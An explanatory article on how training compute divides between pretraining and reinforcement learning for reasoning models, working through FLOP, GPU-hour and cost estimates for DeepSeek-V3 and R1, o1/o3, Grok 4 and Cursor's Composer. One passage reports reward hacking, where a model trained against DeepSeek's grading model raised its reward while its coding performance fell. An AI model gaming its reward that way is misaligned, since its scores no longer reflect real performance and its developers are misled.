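# Reasoning models and the split of training compute between pretraining and post-training

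## What are the stages of training, and what does a training-compute figure measure?

OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5 (February 2025), according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 still performed better on many tasks, including coding and search.

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that a developer's chips perform to produce a model. Forecasters and legislators have used it as a rough guide to what a model can do, because for years models trained with more compute were generally better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of compute estimates, explains the GPT-5 case by saying that OpenAI focused its compute on the later stages of training and on a smaller model.

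### The stages

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. The function's output depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Pretraining comes first. The developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model, which predicts each token from the ones before it. After every batch, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the aim as a broad base of information and contextual understanding. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. It may well answer a question with a list of further questions.

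Post-training covers every training stage after that. One part is fine-tuning on examples, which repeats the next-token procedure on a far smaller set of good answers. Another is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the older form, RL from human feedback, the scores reflect what people prefer. The newer form, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls RL with verifiable rewards, uses scores from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct or code passes its tests.

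A reasoning model is one that has been through a substantial stage of this newer kind of training and writes out a chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, popularised the term. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* calls the stage "reasoning training" and notes that reasoning models still go through the other forms of post-training.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good example because the company published so much about it. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek first pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Two further rounds of training extended the length of text it could handle, first to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model on examples and finally trained it with RL. A month after releasing V3, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning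 model it built by adding reasoning training to the same base model.

### Counting the arithmetic

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which is a speed and is easy to confuse with the total in print.

Nobody has to count the operations one by one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out a short rule. When the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the cost is 2 FLOP per parameter. The training procedure then has to work out how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error. This backward pass involves two calculations per layer of the network, one for the layer's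 parameters and one for its inputs, and each is about as large as the forward pass. That adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses the formula and describes it as the standard approximation for dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

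DeepSeek-V3 is not dense. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters sit in separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gives the arrangement: one shared expert processes every token, and 8 of 256 others join it. A small routing component scores how well the token matches each of the 256 and takes the eight highest. The remaining experts do no arithmetic for that token. So the model has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active ones, and only the active ones belong in the formula. (The rest still get their training, since other tokens go to other experts.) For pretraining this gives

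6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed about 18 times as much for the same text.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, puts training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion from the rule. At that rate, the whole of pretraining would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Most of the difference probably comes from attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, which the rule ignores, and V3's version of it needs an unusually large amount of arithmetic.

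An error of that size is small compared with the uncertainty about models whose developers disclose little. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, sorts the database's figures into three grades, with 90% confidence ranges of a factor of 3, 10 and about 31 either way. GPT-4 falls in the least certain grade because its estimate rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch AI infers compute for some models from their benchmark scores, and it advises leaving those figures out of studies of how compute relates to benchmark performance, because the reasoning would be circular.

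### How compute came to stand for capability

The formula was a by-product of Kaplan and colleagues' study of how a model's performance depends on its size, data and compute. They trained models with anywhere from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters and measured each one's loss, or how badly it predicted text it had not seen. Loss followed a power law, so multiplying the compute by a given factor always lowered the loss by the same proportion. With their exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The pattern was regular enough that a developer could forecast the result of a very expensive run from a series of cheap ones. The network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference within wide limits, so compute worked as a single summary number.

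Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this recommendation and favored larger models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

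Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that models like these were much too large for their data. They trained over 400 models and analysed the results in three ways, one of which was to fit the equation

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The constant E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite data. Enlarging the model shrinks only the second term, so past some point the budget lowers the loss more if it goes to extra text. In all three analyses, the optimal numbers of parameters and tokens grew in roughly equal proportion, each approximately with the square root of compute.

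To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its compute budget matched Gopher's, at nearly 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2020 study to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how quickly the adjustments to the parameters shrink over a run. The 2020 study used one fixed schedule for every run, which made training on less text look worse than it needed to. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the 2020 study also left the parameters that turn tokens into numbers out of its count, while the 2022 study included them. The 2022 result has held up fairly well. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), disputes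 some of the fitted values but reports that other groups have found the same near-equal proportions. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now deliberately go far beyond it, because a small model with a great deal of training is cheap to run.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT generation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that trend. The largest training run Epoch AI listed in July 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 150 times the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V3.

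Two limits on these laws matter for the GPT-5 puzzle. First, they predict loss, and researchers knew only from observation that lower loss led to better coding or better answers. Second, they cover only pretraining, since neither the 2020 study nor the 2022 one fitted a curve for reinforcement learning.

### FLOP, GPU-hours, dollars and research budgets

News reports and company statements about the size of a training run may give any of four quantities: FLOP, GPU-hours, dollars or the whole research budget. DeepSeek-V3 shows how far apart they lie. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* breaks the total down by stage, for a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips:

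| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, which is the share of that peak the job uses. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* multiplies these by the running time. It also warns against comparing chip-time across years. Nvidia's V100, a common chip in 2020, peaks at 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the later H100 at about 1,000 trillion, so an H100 can do about as much in one hour as a V100 can in eight.

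Utilisation for large runs is typically 30–50%, but the figure depends on which peak speed it is measured against. Epoch AI calculates about 23% for DeepSeek-V3, using the chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, the format DeepSeek used for much of the work. Zhao and colleagues report a higher figure, 39–44%, for the same model on the same type of chip, because they use the lower 16-bit peak and count more of the attention arithmetic. The 6-FLOP rule avoids this problem when a developer has published its parameter and token counts, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations.

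To convert FLOP into dollars, Epoch AI divides the FLOP by the speed the chips actually achieve, then multiplies the resulting hours by a rental rate. The $2 an hour in DeepSeek's table is an assumed rental rate, not a measure of what the company paid for its hardware. Because rental rates and chips change, two runs with identical FLOP can have quite different costs.

The research budget is by far the largest of the sums. DeepSeek states that its $5.576 million figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. Training compute, as usually defined, also excludes them and covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes that run as the last step in a long and expensive process. GPT-5 may well have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments, even though its final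 run used less.

### The old split between the stages

Until about September 2024, it made little difference whether a compute figure included post-training. According to Epoch AI, most language models had used about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. It illustrates the ratio with GPT-4.5, at roughly $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. The ratio was even higher for DeepSeek-V3, which used over 500 GPU-hours of pretraining for each GPU-hour of post-training.

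When pretraining used 100 times as much compute as post-training, ignoring post-training made an estimate of total training compute about 1% too low, a negligible error given that even the best grade of estimate in Epoch AI's database allows for an error of a factor of 3. People could therefore estimate a model's training compute as six times its parameters times its pretraining tokens. That shortcut is no longer safe. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) accounts for one full development pipeline, in which reinforcement learning alone took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17% of the compute.

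## How does reasoning training use compute?

Pretraining compute is fairly easy to estimate because the text exists before the run starts. In reasoning training, the model writes most of its training text during the run, so the compute used depends on how many attempts it makes and how long they are.

### One step of reinforcement learning

The best-documented example is R1-Zero, the model DeepSeek made on the way to R1 by applying RL directly to the V3 base model. DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the settings. One step went as follows:

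1. The training program drew 32 problems in maths, coding, science or logic.
2. The model wrote 16 rollouts for each problem, or 512 in all. A rollout is one complete attempt, including the chain of thought. DeepSeek capped each at 32,768 tokens and later at 65,536.
3. A program scored each rollout by checking its final answer or running its code. A second reward encouraged the model to keep its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections.
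4. The program compared each rollout's score with the scores of the other attempts at the same problem.
5. The training procedure adjusted the parameters to make the better rollouts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Step 4 gives the method its name. Each rollout gets an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

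Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A right attempt gets a larger advantage on a hard problem than on an easy one, because fewer attempts succeed. Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage, so training also reinforces any unnecessary steps in a right attempt.

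If all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about the problem from the compute used on those attempts.

DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches of 512, with one update per batch. By the last update, the model had changed a little since generating the rollouts. GRPO limits the harm from this mismatch by capping how much an update can gain from changing a token's probability. It also penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps.

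Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older and widely used method, trains a second model to predict how well an attempt will score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves the compute and memory the second model would need.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 of these steps. Its score on AIME, an American high-school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer throughout training, so later steps used more compute.

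### What a run costs

Training on a token costs 6 FLOP per parameter, as in pretraining. In RL the model also has to write the token first, which takes one more forward pass, or 2 FLOP. That makes 8:

C ≈ S × Q × G × L × N × 8

Here S is the number of steps, Q the problems per step, G the rollouts per problem, L the average number of tokens per rollout, and N the number of active parameters. The product S × Q × G × L is the number of tokens the model generates, which replaces D in the pretraining formula.

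Many runs use more than 8. Checking each rollout against the reference copy takes one more forward pass, which brings the total to 10. Scoring the rollouts with a learned grader as large as the model brings it to 12. PPO's second model adds roughly 6 more if it is as large as the first, because it also needs training. A developer can also reuse the rollouts for another update, which takes 6 more but avoids generating new ones. Rollouts that the developer discards use 2.

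The rule also leaves out attention, which matters more in RL than in pretraining because the rollouts are long. V3 is an extreme case: Epoch AI calculates that the model's attention arithmetic matches its parameter arithmetic at a context of about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Meta's Llama 3 70B. In its estimate for R1, Epoch AI therefore allowed 4 FLOP for generation. It then counted only the backward pass, so its total was also 8 FLOP.

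### Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, a model with 14 billion parameters, had a very small RL stage. Epoch AI works it out from Microsoft's technical report: 90 steps, 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem. It read an average length of about 10,000 tokens off a graph, which is the least certain of the inputs. The model would then have written about 460 million tokens:

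90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 × 14 billion × 6 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Epoch AI used the pretraining factor of 6 here. A factor of 8 gives about 5 × 10¹⁹. With either factor, the RL stage used less than 0.01% as much compute as pretraining.

For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a model with 253 billion parameters, Epoch AI had to work from chip-time. Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours for the RL stage. Epoch AI multiplied this by the H100's 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and assumed 30% utilisation:

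140,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Meta used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, the model Nvidia started from, so the RL stage added about 0.4% to that total. This estimate assumes 30% utilisation, which is typical of pretraining, but Epoch AI noted that RL could be different. At 5% utilisation, the same GPU hours would give only 2.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Both developers had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by other companies' models, so these small RL stages are weak evidence of what it takes to build a leading reasoning model from scratch.

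### DeepSeek-R1, estimated and disclosed

In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's RL run used 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 20% of V3's pretraining compute, and cost about $1 million. The estimate assumed 8,000 steps and an average of 4,000 tokens per rollout. DeepSeek had not said how many problems or rollouts it used per step, so Epoch AI used the numbers from an earlier DeepSeek project, which had 1,024 problems with 64 rollouts each. Epoch AI warned that the number of problems per step was its biggest source of uncertainty.

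DeepSeek published much more in September 2025, when *Nature* printed an expanded version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The paper lists 101,000 H800 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data. The total is 147,000 hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour.

Epoch AI's FLOP estimate is almost certainly too high. It covers only the R1-Zero run, which took 101,000 GPU-hours. An H800 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit FLOP per second, so the run could have used at most 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP at that precision. Even all 147,000 GPU-hours would yield only 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is still below the estimate. If 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak, as it does on the similar H100, DeepSeek would have needed about 85% utilisation to reach the estimate in the R1-Zero run, compared with the roughly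 23% it achieved in pretraining.

The disclosed settings allow a new estimate, but the average answer length is still uncertain because DeepSeek gives it only as a graph. The last column below therefore covers a range from Epoch AI's figure of 4,000 tokens to 10,000. The range extends above Epoch AI's figure because the full run was longer than Epoch AI had assumed and the answers lengthened sharply near the end.

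| R1-Zero's RL run | Epoch AI's estimate | From DeepSeek's disclosed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Rollouts per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Average tokens per rollout | 4,000 | 4,000–10,000 (assumed) |
| Tokens written | 2.1 trillion | 21–53 billion |
| Compute at 8 FLOP | 6.1 × 10²³ | 0.6–1.6 × 10²² |
| Share of V3's pretraining compute | about 20% | 0.2–0.5% |

Epoch AI's estimate was too high by a factor of roughly 40 to 100, almost entirely because it overestimated the number of rollouts per step. Its cost estimate was much closer, at three to four times the disclosed cost. It expected the run to take seven or eight days, and the actual run took 198 hours, just over eight days.

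The dollar figure was closer because DeepSeek's chips did far less arithmetic per hour than Epoch AI had assumed. The new estimate implies a utilisation of about 2–4% of the chips' 16-bit peak over 101,000 chip-hours. Counting the reference model's passes and V3's heavy attention computation would raise that, though probably not above 10%. Epoch AI had considered utilisation of around 5% and dismissed it as unrealistic.

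R1's reasoning training used about 5.5% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining, but probably less than 1% as many FLOP. Converting the GPU-hours to FLOP at pretraining's utilisation would overstate the RL stage's compute several times over.

The correction also affects estimates for other models. Epoch AI later used R1 as a baseline for estimating the training compute of OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Epoch also named R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra as two models with more than 10²³ FLOP of reasoning training, but R1 almost certainly used less. Llama-Nemotron Ultra's RL stage took about as many GPU-hours as R1's on similar chips, and would pass 10²³ FLOP only if Nvidia achieved about 20% utilisation.

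### Why reinforcement learning uses chips poorly

In pretraining, the whole text is available from the start, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. In a rollout, the model has to finish each token before it can start the next, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory each time. Fetching them takes far longer than the arithmetic for one token, so developers usually generate many rollouts at once and use each fetch for all of them.

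That works until the shorter rollouts finish. *Beat the long tail* (2025) profiled a typical set-up in which the number of rollouts still running fell sharply after roughly 100 tokens. The few that remain occupy whole chips but use them inefficiently, and chips with no rollouts left sit idle until the longest one ends.

R1-Zero's settings suggest how much this can matter. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time on 512 chips, or only 16 rollouts per chip even at the start of each round. The 198 hours covered 650 rounds, so each round took about 18 minutes, including its 16 updates. DeepSeek served R1 to customers at around 50 tokens per second. At that speed, a single rollout of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes.

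*TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the waste directly on smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained on maths problems and database queries. Idle chips and shrinking batches together wasted 17–40% of the GPU-hours in each step. In the maths task, 99% of rollouts were under about 20,000 tokens and the longest was 28,000. In the database task, 99% were under about 1,400 tokens and the longest was 15,000, more than ten times the length of nearly all the others.

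Those percentages compare each run's throughput with the best the researchers thought achievable for the same work. That best case already accounts for the slowness of generating one token at a time, so utilisation as usually defined, as a share of the chip's peak, would be even lower.

Waiting may use more GPU time when models are larger and answers are longer. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports that in one run with a 32-billion-parameter model, about half of all GPU time was spent waiting for the slowest worker. Generating rollouts took 70–80% of total training time in its typical tasks. In *TAILROLL* (2026), doubling the answer limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens more than tripled the time per step, from 976 to 3,135 seconds.

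Developers can recover some of this lost time. Jacob and colleagues start training on finished rollouts while the last ones are still running, which made their runs up to 1.36 times as fast. Other systems let the model train on rollouts from older versions of itself, which keeps the chips busy but can make training unstable. DeepSeek had the model predict several tokens ahead and then check the predictions together. Because of methods like these, two developers could run the same number of rollouts on the same model and report very different GPU-hours.

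Estimates of typical RL utilisation vary accordingly. The main text of Epoch AI's March 2026 analysis of research spending assumes 5–20% for RL, while the appendix puts the 10th and 90th percentiles at 1% and 10%. Both give 15–35% for pretraining. Epoch AI does not explain why the RL ranges differ. If pretraining runs at 25% utilisation, an hour of it yields 1.25 to 5 times as many FLOP as an hour of RL by the first range, and 2.5 to 25 times as many by the second. The 2–4% figure for R1-Zero falls within the appendix's range but below the main text's.

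A stage can therefore use most of a project's chip-time without doing most of its arithmetic. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted an existing 30-billion-parameter model to reason in Cantonese. RL took 1,256 GPU-hours, compared with 222 for the two other post-training stages that ran on GPUs. Those hours are a good guide to what the team had to pay for, but they can't be converted to FLOP without a utilisation figure.

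### Problems, environments and graders

More compute helps only if the model has useful problems to train on. Guo and colleagues say reasoning training requires hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough compute.

Problems become less useful for training as the model improves. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 rollouts will be right in about 44% of groups, and those groups give no signal. A problem it solves 1% of the time is worse, because all 16 rollouts will be wrong in about 85% of groups. The useful problems lie in between, so the developer has to keep finding harder ones as the model improves. Epoch AI considers a shortage of suitable problems one possible cause of a stall in the growth of reasoning training.

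DeepSeek's collection was fairly small. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. The competition sites that the coding problems came from do not publish their tests, so DeepSeek had an older model write new ones, then kept those that accepted known correct solutions and caught known wrong ones.

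Checking is harder still when a task has no definite answer. For general helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a grading model on 66,000 pairs of answers. When DeepSeek trained a model against this grader for too long, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on competitive programming fell. The model had learned to exploit the grader, a failure known as reward hacking. Extra compute would have made this problem worse, so DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage.

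Tasks that involve acting, such as fixing a program or booking a flight, also need an environment, which is software where the model can act and a grader can see the result. For coding, this can be a copy of a software project with its tests, and a developer can run a thousand identical copies at once. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that this is why models have improved faster at coding than at operating ordinary software. A shopping site will block a thousand automated customers, so the developer has to build a replica of the site, which currently takes a lot of labour. The essay gives no measurements to support this argument, and it predicts that the obstacle will shrink once models can build the replicas themselves.

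Replicas would not help with tasks whose outcome depends on the outside world, such as winning a court case or building a company. The result may take months, and nobody can rerun the task a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. Epoch AI similarly points out that a robot can take several minutes to attempt loading a dishwasher once, so the model gets very little feedback for the time spent.

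Slow environments also waste chip time, because the model has to wait for each response before it can continue. In Jacob and colleagues' tests, chips were idle for 18.5–30% of GPU-hours on the database task, which required the model to use tools over several turns, and for 13–15% on the maths problems, which needed no tools.

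## How did the share of compute spent on post-training change between 2024 and 2026?

Until late 2024, post-training took about 1% of a typical language model's training compute. In May 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, put the figure for its newest model at 85%, though that includes some further pretraining. Between those dates most developers gave only ratios, and they rarely said whether they were measuring FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars.

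### Why the first increases were cheap

Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and RL takes 1. The developer leaves pretraining alone and multiplies RL by ten, three times over:

| | Pretraining | RL | Total | RL's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1 | 101 | 1% |
| RL × 10 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| RL × 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| RL × 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 91% |

The first tenfold rise adds 9% to the total. The second nearly doubles it, and the third takes it to about eleven times the original. In general, if RL is a share s of the total, multiplying RL by k raises the total by a fraction s × (k − 1). While s is tiny, even a large k adds little to it.

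In Epoch AI's illustrative figures for GPT-4.5, pretraining costs $200 million. Raising post-training spending from $2 million to $20 million is a modest addition to that, but the next tenfold increase would add $180 million and the one after that $1.8 billion.

RL's share of GPU-hours rises sooner than its share of FLOPs, because RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. If each FLOP of RL takes five times as much GPU time as a FLOP of pretraining, RL accounts for a third of the GPU-hours after the first tenfold rise and five-sixths after the second.

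RL's share can also rise because pretraining shrinks. If RL stays at 10 units of compute, cutting pretraining from 100 units to 50 raises RL's share from 9% to 17%.

### From o1 to o3

In January 2025, four months after o1-preview's release, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that spending on the RL stage was "small for all players" and that raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were rushing to increase this spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

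At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of what DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used. DeepSeek's later figure for R1, $294,000, is within Amodei's range. Epoch AI is unsure whether Amodei had particular models in mind or was using round numbers to make a point. He was presumably guessing about other companies' models from Anthropic's experience.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, four months after the full version of o1. At the launch, it showed a chart of AIME maths competition scores against training compute, with the final o3 at ten times the compute of the final o1. The presenters did not explain whether the axis showed all training compute or only the compute used for RL.

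It almost certainly meant RL. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on AIME. If that were its total training compute, Epoch AI argues, the model would have been hopeless at AIME, and OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with most of their pretraining missing. DeepSeek's results support this argument, because the V3 base model, with all of its pretraining, scored only 15.6% on AIME at the start of R1-Zero's RL run.

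OpenAI's written announcement, *Introducing o3 and o4 mini*, also suggests that the axis shows RL compute, because it describes "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" in a passage about scaling up RL. If the axis showed total compute, and RL had started at 1% of the total, RL compute would have had to grow about 900-fold in four months.

o1's post-training compute is unknown, so R1, which had very similar benchmark scores, is used here as a substitute. Ten times Epoch AI's original estimate for R1-Zero is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice the compute for V3's entire pretraining. Ten times an estimate based on DeepSeek's disclosed settings is much smaller, at 0.6–1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2–5% of V3's pretraining compute.

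The smaller estimate could be too low for o3. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably a bigger model than R1, which would make each rollout use more compute, and OpenAI may have used many more rollouts. But the tenfold increase is compatible with RL still being a small part of o3's training. If RL compute had kept growing tenfold every four months, it would not have stayed small for long, so Epoch AI expected the growth to slow.

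### Grok 4 and parity with pretraining

xAI was the first large developer to claim that RL had caught up with pretraining. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the announcement from July of that year, describes RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. A slide at the launch showed Grok 4's RL compute level with its pretraining compute, and its pretraining level with Grok 3's. According to The Information, xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

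These claims are consistent with each other and with the second tenfold rise in the table above, where RL compute goes from 10 to 100 while pretraining stays at 100. Total training compute then less than doubles, from 110 to 200. xAI's announcement also mentions "over an order of magnitude more compute" than before, which the news item *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* took to mean the whole of training, but if the slide is right, it can only mean RL.

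The slide also implies that Grok 3's RL already used a tenth as much compute as its pretraining. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, a month after Amodei said RL spending was small at every company. Either xAI was well ahead of other companies in scaling RL, or the slide was a rough illustration.

xAI did not specify whether RL matched pretraining in FLOP or in GPU-time. A rough calculation favours GPU-time. Epoch AI's database puts Grok 4's training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so an even split would give RL 2.5 × 10²⁶. If the 200,000 GPUs each peak at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, as an H100 does, and RL ran at 10% utilisation, then

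2.5 × 10²⁶ / (200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1) ≈ 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

That is roughly the whole time between the releases of Grok 3 and Grok 4, even if every GPU in the cluster were used only for this. At 20% utilisation, the top of Epoch AI's range for RL, it would take 72 days, which is possible. xAI credits new infrastructure and algorithms with a sixfold gain in compute efficiency, but that could mean either higher utilisation or fewer rollouts for the same improvement.

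If pretraining and RL took equal GPU-time, RL accounted for less than half of the FLOP, between 4% and 44% given Epoch AI's utilisation ranges. xAI's prices for Grok 4, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, are weak evidence of where in that range the share fell. Reading a prompt uses chips in much the same way as pretraining, so if the price gap reflects chip-time, writing is about a fifth as efficient as pretraining. If all of RL were that inefficient, its share would be 17%. The true share could be higher, because RL also includes training on the finished rollouts, which is more efficient than writing them.

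### DeepSeek passes a tenth

DeepSeek's figures are lower and better documented. Post-training used 0.2% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for V3 and 5.5% for R1. For V3.2, released in December 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If that refers to V3's original pretraining, the budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice R1's.

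DeepSeek raised its post-training budget because it thought open models were falling behind the leading closed ones, partly because they used too little compute for post-training. It built over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for tool-use tasks. It also changed the model's attention mechanism so that each token attends to 2,048 selected earlier tokens instead of all of them. At a context length of 128,000 tokens, this cuts the main attention arithmetic by a factor of 64, although selecting the tokens takes some extra computation. The same compute budget can therefore produce more rollouts.

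The figure of "more than 10%" is hard to interpret, partly because DeepSeek also trained specialist models. It trained separate ones for areas such as mathematics, programming and search, each with its own large RL run, and used them to generate training data for V3.2. It then trained V3.2 itself with thousands of steps of RL. A budget for the whole post-training project would include the specialists' RL, but a strict count of V3.2's training compute would not, because the specialists are not the released model.

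The other is continued pretraining, which is further next-token training on a model that has finished its main pretraining run. DeepSeek used 946 billion tokens of it to adapt V3.2 to the new attention mechanism. By the 6-FLOP rule, this took about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 6% of V3's original pretraining but at least 13 times R1-Zero's whole RL run. DeepSeek counts this as pretraining, but another company could count the same work as part of its own additional training, and Cursor does something similar.

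The 10% is also a share of cost. RL runs at lower utilisation than pretraining, so its share measured in FLOP would be smaller, probably no more than 8% of pretraining if the budget was only just over 10%.

### When post-training exceeds pretraining

Cursor reached much higher shares by starting from models that other companies had already pretrained. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026), Cursor reported that it had scaled RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model it used for Composer 1, and that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model had. If nearly all of that post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL must have used more than 5% as much compute as pretraining. Cursor named neither the base model nor the amount of compute in the announcement, so outsiders cannot reproduce the comparison.

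In March 2026, users of Cursor's Composer 2 noticed references to Kimi, a family of open models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and asked Cursor to explain. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson replied that the base model accounted for roughly 25% of Composer 2's total compute. So Cursor had added about three times as much compute as Moonshot had used.

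Much of that was continued pretraining rather than RL. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two main stages: continued pretraining, mostly on code, and then RL on coding tasks. The base model was Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, calls the amount of continued pretraining "almost sort of pre-training scale" and says Composer 1 had relied on RL alone.

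Cursor had a reason to spend compute on both continued pretraining and RL. It gave a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed each with a short round of fine-tuning, and then ran identical RL on all three. The versions that predicted code better before RL earned higher rewards after it.

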